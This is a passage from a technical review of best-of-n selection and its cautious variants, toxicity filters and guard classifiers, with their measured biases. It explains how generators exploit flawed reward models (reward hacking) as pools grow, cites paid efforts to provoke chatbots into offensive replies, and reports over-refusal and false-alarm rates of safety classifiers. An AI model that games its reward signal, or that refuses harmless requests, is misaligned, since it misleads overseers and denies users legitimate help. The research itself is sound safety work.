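Which result applies depends on the task. People usually judge a chat assistant's answers by comparing them, so win rate is a reasonable goal and Sriraman and Block's result is more relevant. In a search for a new drug, one exceptional candidate may be worth more than all the others combined, so average quality is the better measure. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal under both. Sriraman and Block also note that in Huang's experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the more cautious rule, either in accuracy or in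 the number of samples needed.

The papers agree that too large a pool makes the output worse. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the term for this harm is proportional to the pool size n times the pairwise error, apart from a logarithmic factor. Huang's team also observed quality rise and then fall as the pool grew in experiments with real models, where it used a public reward model to select answers to grade-school maths problems from several generators.

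Both optimality results for best-of-n also assume that someone has chosen n well, which requires some knowledge of the answers' true quality. A developer can check a sample of answers and find the pool size that works best on average. But Yano's results show that accuracy can fall on some problems while the average rises, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins for a particular prompt.

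## Selection rules that hold back from the top score

A developer who knows the best pool size can limit the harm from discriminator errors by drawing only that many candidates. Other selection rules allow a larger pool but rely less on its highest score. Most of these rules have a setting that controls how strongly they favour high scores, and the developer usually needs some knowledge of true quality to choose it well.

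### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws and scores n candidates as usual, then picks one at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a better chance. If s_i is the score of candidate i, its probability is

P(i) = e^(λ·s_i) / (e^(λ·s₁) + … + e^(λ·s_n))

The setting λ controls how much the scores matter. The table shows the probabilities for three candidates.

| Score | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
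| 3.0 | 57% | 92% |
| 2.5 | 35% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 8% | under 0.01% |

With λ = 0, all candidates are equally likely to be chosen, which is the same as taking a single sample. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but soft best-of-n also depends on the gaps between them. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so a λ that suits one reward model may be far too high for another. Replacing the scores with ranks between 0 and 1 avoids this problem.

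If λ stays fixed while the pool grows, the output approaches a distribution proportional to p(x) · e^(λ·s(x)), often called the tilted distribution. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same optimum. With ranks as scores and λ = 5, selection can make a text at most about five times as likely, however large the pool. Best-of-n can make it almost n times as likely. A fixed λ therefore limits how far a larger pool can push the output towards overrated texts.

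Randomising also gives up some of the benefit of an accurate discriminator. Aminian and colleagues conclude from their theory and experiments that randomising helps most when the discriminator is poor.

### Randomising the pool size

Khalaf and colleagues propose a related rule, Best-of-Poisson. The program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that the pool is never empty, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many candidates. With μ = 15, pools average 16 candidates, and about 96% have between 9 and 24.

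Choosing the pool size at random makes the output almost match the tilted distribution. At the same average score, its KL divergence from the generator is at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilted distribution's, assuming the scores are ranks. The rule has one setting, μ, instead of two, and a developer can change it to imitate models trained with different KL penalties without training them.

Best-of-n already comes within one percentage point of the highest possible win rate at its KL divergence, so Best-of-Poisson has little room to improve on it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, describe the gain from Best-of-Poisson as limited for a similar reason. Randomising the pool size also does not prevent reward hacking. In Khalaf's experiments, true quality rose and then fell as μ increased, as it did when n increased.

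### HedgeTune: finding the peak with labelled answers

HedgeTune, from the same paper, chooses n, λ or μ. It needs a set of texts with both discriminator scores and true-quality labels. The labels can come from an exact check, or from a judge or a stronger reward model that costs too much to run on every request. The method has three steps:

1. Replace each discriminator score with its rank u, between 0 and 1.
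2. Use the labels to calculate how average quality would change if the setting rose slightly.
3. Search for the setting at which this change is zero.

In best-of-n, the best n is the one at which q(u) · (1/n + ln u) averages zero over the returned texts, where q(u) is the true quality at rank u. In soft best-of-n, the best λ is the one at which the covariance between score and true quality within a pool averages zero, with each candidate weighted by its chance of selection. If the covariance is positive, a higher λ would still improve true quality.

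Suppose a text's quality equals its rank on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of texts have quality 0. The average quality of best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) · 0.95^(n+1). It peaks at n = 3.94, which HedgeTune rounds to 4. Average quality is 0.45 for a single sample, 0.62 at n = 4, 0.39 at n = 16 and 0.006 at n = 100.

A zero slope can also mark the worst setting, because some discriminators make quality fall before it rises, so the developer has to compare quality on both sides of it. The result is only an average over the labelled prompts. Trying several settings can also work, and Khalaf and colleagues recommend this when only preference data are available.

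### Tests of soft selection

Khalaf and colleagues tested these rules on general instructions with a 1.4-billion-parameter generator, 44-million-parameter reward models and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. They used a larger reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. With a well-chosen λ, soft best-of-n reached the peak quality and did not decline as the pool grew. It outperformed best-of-n with too many candidates but only matched best-of-n with the right number. The same applies to the 10% gain in their single-prompt experiment, which compared the two rules at equal pool sizes.

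Gains were smaller in a test on robot control. To study reward hacking in robots, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a generator called π0.5, which proposes short sequences of arm movements from camera images and a written instruction. The discriminator was a physics simulator that predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress. They added errors to the simulator, such as 10-centimetre noise in the predicted positions of objects. The robot carried out five steps of the chosen sequence, and then the system drew a new pool.

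Khattar and colleagues tried pools of up to 75 candidates on 60 simulated cases, running each case ten times, and tested soft selection at n = 75. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of runs safely and broke a safety constraint in 10.3%. The table compares top-score selection with the soft setting they highlight for each type of error.

| Simulator error | λ | Safe completion: top score → soft | Violations: top score → soft |
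|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

These improvements are modest, and some may be due to chance. With 600 runs per figure, the standard error of a difference in safe completion is about 2.9 points. The best λ also depended on the type of error, which a developer may not know beforehand. Because n stayed at 75, the gains were measured only against a large pool and may not hold against a smaller, well-chosen one.

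Taking the top score from an error-free simulator gave 49.8% safe completion, less than soft selection achieved with two of the faulty simulators. This difference could also be due to chance, or a score based on only five steps may not reliably predict the outcome of the whole task, even when the simulator is accurate.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues designed the cautious rule that can reach their theoretical lower limit on lost quality. It is called InferenceTimePessimism, and it aims to multiply the generator's probability of each text by

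w(x) = max{0, (s(x) − c) / β}

Texts that score below the cutoff c get a weight of zero, and above c the weight rises linearly with the score. The developer sets β, and the program chooses c so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β lowers the cutoff and spreads the choice over more texts.

The straight line limits reliance on rare high scores. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, no weight can be much above 10. The corresponding exponential rule, e^(s/β), can multiply one text's probability relative to another's by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Huang and colleagues derive the straight line by maximising the average score minus β times a penalty on the coverage coefficient C, the average ratio of new to old probabilities. Keeping C small limits the discriminator's average error on the output, which is at most ε · √C, where ε is its typical error on the generator's ordinary texts.

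The program works as follows:

1. Draw n texts and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the weights average 1 over the pool.
3. Go through a set of n samples in order and accept each with probability w(x)/M, where M is the weight of a text with the highest possible score.
4. Return the first text accepted.

Suppose four candidates score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the maximum possible score is 1, and β = 0.2. The cutoff is then 0.47, and the weights are 2.17, 1.67, 0.17 and 0. The acceptance probabilities are 81%, 63%, 6% and 0%. Over many draws from candidates like these, the first would make up 54% of the outputs, the second 42% and the third 4%. With β = 0.05, the cutoff rises to 0.75, and the first two candidates would make up 75% and 25% of the outputs.

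The rule can reject every sample. In theory the program then returns one more random draw, but in the experiments it used best-of-n instead.

Huang and colleagues prove that any fixed β guarantees a minimum level of quality however large n becomes, though quality that starts above this minimum can still fall towards it. The ideal β is about ε/√C, but developers usually know neither ε nor C, so they need labelled answers to set β. The guarantee can also require more samples than a well-tuned best-of-n, roughly 1/ε compared with 1/ε^(2/3). For an error of 0.001, that is about 1,000 samples compared with 100, ignoring constants and the effect of coverage.

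The experiments covered school and competition mathematics and college-level questions, using generators of 2 to 7 billion parameters and reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion. The next table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample for one generator, Mistral-7B. Both methods could use up to 8,192 samples, and InferenceTimePessimism used its best β.

| Reward model | GSM8K: cautious rule | GSM8K: best-of-8,192 | MATH: cautious rule | MATH: best-of-8,192 |
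|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | +4% | −12% | +10% | −20% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +25% | +22% | +46% | +47% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +57% | +58% | +130% | +133% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | +53% | +64% | +91% | +102% |

The cautious rule prevented a loss with the weakest reward model but reduced the gain with the strongest. The 11-point gap on GSM8K is much larger than the standard errors of about 2 points, while the gap on MATH is uncertain. Huang and colleagues examined one GSM8K problem in detail and found that ArmoRM scored the best correct answer above every incorrect one. In such a case, a large pool is safe and the cautious rule only makes the output worse.

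InferenceTimePessimism performed about as well as best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Huang and colleagues expected this because the answers were simply right or wrong, a case where their theory also favours a well-tuned best-of-n. They suggest that the rule may help more when the quality of a whole proof counts, not just its final answer.

### Choosing at random from the top group

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule with a similar purpose. The program draws n texts, keeps the top n/M by score (rounded up), and returns one of these at random. With n = 64 and M = 16, it chooses among the top four. If n is no larger than M, only one text remains and the rule is the same as ordinary best-of-n.

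As the number of candidates n grows, the output approaches the generator's distribution restricted to the top 1/M of its texts by discriminator score. Selection then makes any text at most M times as likely as under the generator alone, so the bound on harm from discriminator errors depends on M and stops growing with n. Adding candidates only identifies the top group more accurately, which raises the win rate by at most about 1/n.

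M still has to suit the discriminator, so choosing it takes the same kind of knowledge as choosing n. Sriraman and Block's case for the rule is theoretical. They expect it to perform much like best-of-n but without getting worse as n grows, and they expect best-of-n to remain the main method where that advantage does not matter. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can fall short of the best achievable win rate by many times more than their rule does, even when both use their best settings.

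The table compares the rules on the earlier example, where the top 5% of texts are worthless. Each rule uses its best setting, and ranks serve as scores.

| Rule | Best setting | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | none | 0.45 |
| Best-of-n | n = 4 | 0.62 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 4.5 draws on average | 0.60 |
| Soft best-of-n, very large pool | λ = 4.5 | 0.59 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, very large pool | β = 0.13 | 0.65 |
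| Random choice from the top group, very large pool | top 31% | 0.69 |

All these rules score much higher than best-of-100, which scores 0.006, but none beats best-of-4 by more than 0.07, and two do slightly worse. A different pattern of errors could change how the rules rank. Tuning both n and λ would make soft best-of-n at least as good as best-of-4, because best-of-4 is soft best-of-4 with a very large λ.

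### Penalising unfamiliar texts

The rules above hold back from high scores even when nothing suggests that a particular score is wrong. Yu and colleagues instead use a method they call caution, which lowers the scores of texts that differ from the generator's usual output because the discriminator is more likely to be wrong about them.

They first draw ordinary answers from the generator and train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. This does not require knowing which answers are correct. The network learns to predict familiar texts well and tends to make larger errors on unusual ones. At run time, the program measures the squared prediction error e(x) for each candidate and returns the one with the highest

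s(x) − λ · e(x)

One rule subtracts λ times each candidate's error from its score and selects the candidate with the highest result. With λ = 0.8, a candidate with a score of 2.0 and an error of 1.5 gets 0.8, while one with a score of 1.6 and an error of 0.3 gets 1.36 and is selected. Choosing a good λ still requires some labelled answers.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the reward model, with pools of 1 to 512 samples. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems, then tested it on GSM8K, the harder MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best pool size, followed by the accuracy at 512.

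| Task | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 81.3% / 80.3% | 82.6% / 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 12.3% / 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 22.9% / 22.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined score beat best-of-n by 9.6 points at n = 512 and by 3.3 points when each method used its best n. The second gain is more impressive because choosing n well could not have provided it. At the best n, the gains were only 0.8 points on MATH-500 and 1.2 on BIG-Bench Hard, and each accuracy had a margin of error of about one point.

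On both harder tasks, the system did best when it ignored the reward model's score and used the penalty alone, which selects the most familiar text. Combining the penalty with the reward model's score reduced the decline at large n but did not always stop it. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy with the combined score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one of Yu's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also didn't give the final number in the required format. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. The penalty can detect an unusual format without detecting a mistake in the reasoning.

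The predictor has to fail on unfamiliar text, so its design matters. Larger predictors matched the representations more closely but selected slightly worse answers, probably because they also predicted unusual texts well. A common way to detect novelty in reinforcement learning is to predict the output of a randomly initialised network instead. This gave 74.9% at n = 512, compared with 81.0% for predicting the reward model's representations at the same penalty weight.

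Unfamiliar texts are not always bad, though. A rare, excellent answer may get a large penalty, and a common mistake may get none.

### Stopping early without labels

Yano and colleagues propose a way to decide, without labelled answers, when to stop sampling for each prompt. The method uses their formula for n*, the pool size at which the top wrong answer scores as high as the top correct one. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the candidates' scores and assumes the group with the higher average contains the correct answers. If the lower group has the wider spread, the method calculates n* and stops there instead of using its full sampling budget.

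In the earlier example where accuracy peaked at about eight candidates, the rule would stop at 23 if the fit were perfect, and accuracy there is only two percentage points below the peak. Yano and colleagues report that the rule was effective in their experiments, which used synthetic data and the scores of real reward models. Its main advantage is that fitting two distributions takes almost no computation compared with generating more text.

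The rule fails when the discriminator gives wrong answers the higher average score, because it then treats them as the correct ones. If the correct answers have the wider spread of scores, the rule stops sampling just as they begin to compete for the top score. If the wrong answers also have the wider spread, the rule keeps sampling while accuracy falls towards zero. The two groups may also differ in something other than correctness, such as length, especially when every answer to a prompt is wrong. Because n* is very sensitive to the estimated spreads, a small pool may not give a reliable stopping point.

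### Using several discriminators

An ensemble scores each text with several discriminators and combines the results. The program can average the scores, or take the lowest one so that a text ranks high only if every discriminator gives it a high score. Averaging requires no labels, but the scores have to be on comparable scales.

Averaging reduces errors only where the discriminators disagree. If k discriminators each have error variance V_e, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

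V_e · (1/k + (1 − 1/k) · ρ)

In the winner's-curse example, the discriminator overrated the winner of a pool of 100 by 0.56 on average. Averaging the scores of four discriminators with independent errors reduces the overestimate to 0.15. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it only falls to 0.40. Reward models trained on similar preferences may share a bias toward long answers, which averaging does not remove.

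In a 2023 paper, Eisenstein and colleagues found experimentally that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Yu and colleagues consider ensembles impractical for many organisations, because good reward models are expensive and most organisations train only one per domain. Publicly available reward models lower that cost, and Weaver's gains show that combining existing discriminators can be worthwhile.

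### Errors that selection cannot remove

These rules only choose among texts already in the pool, so they are as limited as best-of-n when the model rarely produces a good text. They also sometimes pass over a good text that the discriminator ranked first.

A selection rule also cannot exclude errors that don't show up in the information it uses. Khattar and colleagues tested a strict safety filter on saved pools of robot actions. The filter discarded every action that the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining action with the most progress. The chosen action was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when there were 5 candidates, and in 161 when there were 75. The simulator had given these unsafe actions a perfect safety score, so a stricter threshold would not have removed them.

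Changing the weights on safety and progress helped in one group of tasks near simulated human hands. Safe completions under soft selection rose from 34 to 43 out of 50 when the simulated arm responded too strongly. Across the 57 cases not used to choose the weights, the same change raised safe completion only from 52.3% to 53.9%, and it made results worse when the simulated arm responded too weakly. Correcting the simulator had a clearer effect on safety. Choosing the top-scoring candidate out of 75 produced an average violation rate of 9.1% across the three faulty simulators and 4.5% with the accurate one.

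## Toxicity filtering: where classifiers and people disagree

Selection is often used to filter out toxic language, but this is difficult because people disagree about what is toxic and classifiers often react to words regardless of context. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind filtered a generator's output with one classifier, then checked the results with a second classifier and with people.

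### The filter and its automatic scores

This is the filter from the earlier fluency test. It sampled up to four continuations and returned the first that scored below 0.01 for toxicity, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The 1.4-billion-parameter generator was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. The classifier was a version of BERT (a language model often used for classification) fine-tuned on online comments with soft labels. It was 96.8% accurate on held-out comments.

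The team evaluated toxicity with a different classifier, Perspective API, a commercial moderation tool. Perspective counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The prompts came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a set made by cutting in half 100,000 web sentences spread evenly over four ranges of toxicity. A generator writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the table gives the chance that at least one scores above 0.5 on Perspective.

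| System | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Run-time filter | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Generator trained on filtered data | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Plug and Play (steering) | 5% | 25% | 76% |
| Filtered training data and run-time filter | 1% | 1% | 8% |

The run-time filter did better than steering or filtered training data alone. With continuations of up to 100 tokens, the results were similar, including 29% on toxic prompts.

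The 31% shows the limits of a small pool. The benchmark scores each prompt by the worst of 25 texts, so as few as 1.5% of the returned texts could have been toxic, but even that is surprisingly high. If toxic continuations were equally common on every toxic prompt, the original generator's 87% would mean that 7.8% of its draws were toxic. Four draws in a row would then all be toxic about four times in 100,000, so an accurate filter would almost never have to return a toxic text.

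Some prompts must therefore have produced toxic text much more often than others, or the two classifiers must have disagreed about some texts. The next table shows the effect of variation between prompts, assuming the filter makes no mistakes.

| Toxic share of draws | At least one toxic text in 25, no filter | With a pool of four |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 0.2% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 80% |
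| 70% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

A pool of four almost eliminates occasional toxicity but helps little when the generator usually continues a prompt with an insult. The 8% in the last row of the results supports this explanation, because the filter was the same but the generator wrote toxic text less often and so gave it better candidates.

### What people thought of the same texts

Low scores on Perspective are only useful if people agree with them. The 49 annotators who rated fluency also judged whether each continuation added to any toxicity in the prompt. Because high-scoring texts had become rare, the team oversampled them and corrected for this when calculating averages.

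Human ratings of toxicity did fall, and systems with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower human ratings too. But agreement was poor on the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75. After strong interventions, people considered most of these texts harmless. (For the system that combined all three methods, only three texts scored that high, so its result means little.)

Some false alarms may come from the spelling of harmless words. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.90 to a description of a beer with "a hint of spiciness" and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass lessons that mentioned "spiccato", a bowing technique. Both words begin with the letters of an ethnic slur.

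Many others mentioned an identity group. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the original generator's continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. Among flagged texts from the generator trained on the most strictly filtered data, that share rose to 30.2%, and the share mentioning "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 flagged texts and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

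As toxic text becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what a classifier flags, even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of all texts are toxic, 18% of the flagged texts are false alarms, but if only 1% are toxic, 71% are false alarms. Perspective was also scoring text unlike the comments it was trained on. Gehman's team compared its results with their own judgements on 100 human-written texts and 100 GPT-2 texts, and the two matched on 88% of the human-written texts but only 80% of GPT-2's.

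The human ratings are also an inexact standard. Agreement between annotators was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The instructions did not specify whether sarcasm, neutral reports of crime, or rudeness towards a hateful group should count as toxic.

### Where the bias comes from

A toxicity classifier can learn to treat a group's name or dialect as a sign of toxicity. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two causes. Many abusive comments are aimed at minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in the toxic examples. Annotators who don't know African American English also tend to mistake it for offensive language.

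*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so the bias came partly from the labels.

Welbl's team found the same pattern in Perspective, which scored 27.9% of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English. Perspective also exaggerated the difference between dialects when the team used such tweets as prompts. It flagged at least one of the original generator's 25 samples for 72% of the African American English prompts and 59% of the others. Human annotators found almost no difference, giving the texts an average toxicity of 0.11 for African American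 English prompts and 0.10 for the others. Those averages come from 100 texts per dialect, enough to cast doubt on the 13-point gap but not to rule out a smaller one.

### What filtering removes

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well detoxified systems could still model text by and about different groups. Their clearest evidence of harm comes from generators trained on filtered data, so it does not show that selecting samples at run time has the same effect. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the training documents. The resulting generator's loss rose more on tweets in African American English than on those in white-aligned English, and more on sentences about actresses than on those about male actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the original generator had predicted best.

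For filtering at run time, the paper reports only small increases in loss. These do not rule out bias, because the per-token loss spreads the effect of rejecting a text over all its tokens. The same figures can give a rough estimate of how many texts the filter rejects. With the acceptance probability of 10⁻⁸ from the earlier example, each rejection adds 18.4 to the loss for the whole text. With a threshold of 0.01, the loss on Wikipedia sentences rose by 0.21 to 0.30 per token, depending on the group. If the sentences average 25 tokens, that means the filter rejected between 29% and 41% of them:

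0.21 × 25 / 18.4 = 0.29 and 0.30 × 25 / 18.4 = 0.41

The largest increases were for actresses and Hispanic Americans, and the smallest were for Asian Americans and European Americans. Differences in sentence length could explain some of this variation, so it is weak evidence of bias between groups. The increases are better evidence that the threshold was too strict, since few Wikipedia sentences about actors are toxic. At a threshold of 0.05, the same calculation gives 3% to 7%. The actual experiment was also less severe than this calculation, because the system still returned a sample if all four draws failed.

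Ranking can remove a subject more completely than a threshold can. Suppose all of a generator's replies are harmless and 10% of them mention a gay person. The classifier scores those replies 0.03 and the rest 0.02. A threshold of 0.05 would keep every reply. Returning the lowest-scoring of four candidates would leave a mention only when all four contain one, which would happen once in 10,000 replies.

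Albert Xu's team tested this kind of selection with human judges. Their filter drew ten continuations from GPT-2 and returned the one a classifier scored least toxic. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in African American English and 50 in white-aligned English. Crowdworkers compared each result with ordinary GPT-2 output. For the filter and three other detoxification methods, quality was consistently lower on the African American English prompts, especially in staying on topic. This is more direct evidence about selection than the training-data results, but 100 prompts shared among four methods are too few for a precise estimate. The filter also reduced toxicity less than the other methods, because GPT-2 rarely wrote a non-toxic continuation of a toxic prompt.

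### Filters for chatbots

A stricter filter usually removes more harmless text, but better training data can reduce both false alarms and missed toxic text. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, showed this with BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Their classifiers checked the user's message and the bot's reply. If they flagged either one, the bot changed the subject, for example by offering to talk about paddleboarding.

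Jing Xu's team paid people to provoke chatbots into offensive replies, as the LaMDA team later did, and trained a new classifier on about 5,000 of these conversations. The table compares this classifier with earlier filters. Human judges rated the replies to 180 provocative conversations, and the last column shows how often the bot changed the subject in ordinary chat.

| Filter | Acceptable replies when provoked | Subject changed in ordinary chat |
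|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| Older safety classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| Improved safety classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Classifier also trained on provoked chatbots | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| Sensitive-topic classifier | 73.3% | 8.0% |

The classifier trained on conversations in which people provoked chatbots was the safest and least intrusive. The test conversations came from the same kind of exercise as its training data, so it may work less well against new tactics. The sensitive-topic classifier, which avoided subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice, was the only filter that made people significantly less willing to keep talking to the bot. Blocking offensive words was ineffective because the bot could still write offensive replies without them.

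### Safety classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Developers now often use guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. On ordinary subjects, these models raise very few false alarms. In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), models answered questions from five collections on subjects such as mathematics and programming. Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, flagged fewer than 0.1% of the questions and of the answers.

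Harmless text that resembles harmful text is harder to classify. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guard models with six general-purpose models prompted to do the same task. The table gives averages over six English benchmarks, each with about 100 harmful and 100 harmless items.

| Classifier | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |
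| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |

All four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but the two with the fewest also missed the most harm. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains some of its misses. The training data for Aegis and WildGuard overlapped with some of the benchmarks, so their results may overstate how well they perform. These error rates depend on each model's threshold, which ranking doesn't use, so a classifier that misses many harmful texts could still be of some use for ranking.

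Some general-purpose models still misclassify text that mentions identity groups. On a benchmark of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 94% of the harmless ones, including a sentence about how freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 1% of the harmless statements but missed 72% of the toxic ones, including a call to exclude disabled children from public schools. Prompted classifiers can also be unstable. On another benchmark, swapping the letters of the two answer options cut Gemma-2-9B's false-alarm rate from 25% to 6% but raised its miss rate from 12% to 30%.

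The best results on over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, are much better. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a guard model that wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard over-refusal test. In Hu's experiments, the general-purpose models flagged 9% to 97% of a sample from the same test. Benchmark labels can also be wrong. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its guard model's apparent errors to doubtful labels, though the model sometimes flagged harmless questions about family gatherings or romantic interest.

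In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on sentences from real web text that at least one older data filter had already flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 30.1% of those mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men. The other two guard models showed gaps in the same direction.

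These gaps do not isolate the effect of the identity word, because the groups appeared in different sentences. A list of sexual terms also matched more of the transgender sentences, 76.8% against 48.5%, so the content may have differed too. In a separate sample of 500 sentences, annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. This figure is not a false-alarm rate for chatbot output, because two linguistics students made the judgements, the sample favoured cases where the systems disagreed, and the question was whether to remove the text from training data.

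### Dialects and languages

Recent measurements show that dialect bias persists, although few of them use the output of language models. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters of image generators on five English dialects. One filter's false-alarm rate was 28 percentage points higher for prompts in Chicano English than for similar prompts in standard English. Spelling errors of similar size did not explain the gap, and there was almost no gap for Indian English. Changing the threshold may not help, because *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model wrongly flagged more African American English than standard English at almost every threshold.

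Classifiers for attributes other than toxicity can also misjudge dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best emotion classifiers falsely detected anger more often in African American English and falsely detected joy less often. A system that selects for cheerful replies could therefore select against the dialect.

Reward models may have a similar bias, but the evidence is mixed. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a set of rules to convert benchmark texts into African American English, then tested 17 reward models. The models' average accuracy fell by 4 points, and all 17 scored the mainstream versions higher. But on pairs written by people, 11 of the 17 gave the African American English version the higher average score, though some of the differences were tiny. The first result may be largely because the rule-based versions were awkward,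 since the people who checked one set of rules rated its output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

Classifiers also still work better in some languages than in others. *AfriGuard* (2026) trained a 270-million-parameter classifier on safety data in English and ten African languages. The classifier was competitive with the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, so suitable training data can make up for a much smaller model size. However, it still did better in English than in the African languages.

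### Judging the result independently

The classifier that selects the texts cannot also measure how well selection worked. If a system discards every reply that its classifier flags, the same classifier will flag none of the rest, and the system will "appear to be perfect", as Jing Xu's team points out. Using a different classifier avoids this problem, but the result depends heavily on how similar the two classifiers are. If both were trained on online comments with the same biases, both may give a good score to a system that has stopped mentioning gay people.

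The second classifier may also be less accurate than the first. In Welbl's experiment, the rank correlation between human ratings and the scores of the second classifier, Perspective, was 0.49 for the original generator and 0.35 after run-time filtering. For the filter's own classifier, the correlation was 0.59 before filtering and 0.62 after. A second classifier is therefore useful for quick comparisons during development, but people have to make the final judgement.

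Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare failures. If annotators read 300 random replies and find none toxic, the true rate could still be about 1%. Welbl's team made better use of its annotators' time by including more texts with high toxicity scores and correcting for this afterwards. This also exposed the annotators to more toxic text, so the team limited high-scoring texts to 30% of the sample. Even so, 62% of the annotators said at some point that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic language.

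Annotators should also read some of the rejected candidates, because ratings of the returned texts show only how much toxicity got through the filter, not how many harmless texts it discarded. Comparing the false-alarm rate for rejected texts that mention a group or use a dialect with the rate for other rejected texts would reveal the bias directly.

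## Acting earlier: scoring unfinished text and training on selected samples

When an attribute has to hold throughout a text, ranking finished texts wastes most of the computation. Suppose a text has ten blocks, such as paragraphs, and each block independently has a 50% chance of having the attribute. As with the ten independent attributes earlier, only one text in 1,024 has it throughout, on average, and a 95% chance of drawing at least one such text takes 3,067 texts, or 30,670 blocks. The average rejected text has about five good blocks, which the program discards along with the bad ones.

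Selecting at every block avoids most of this waste. The program draws eight versions of the first block, keeps the best, draws eight continuations of it, and so on. At least one of eight blocks is good with probability 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, so all ten steps succeed 96% of the time. This takes 80 block draws, as many as ranking eight whole texts, which would succeed 0.8% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the blocks are independent and that the scorer always picks a good block when one is available. If the scorer fails to do so 5% of the time, the success rate drops from 96% to 58%. The independence assumption can also fail, because a block that looks fine can make a good ending impossible.

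*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap for rejection sampling. The number of draws needed when sampling whole texts can double with every added block, while sampling block by block with a perfect scorer takes about two draws per block.

### Scoring what a text will become

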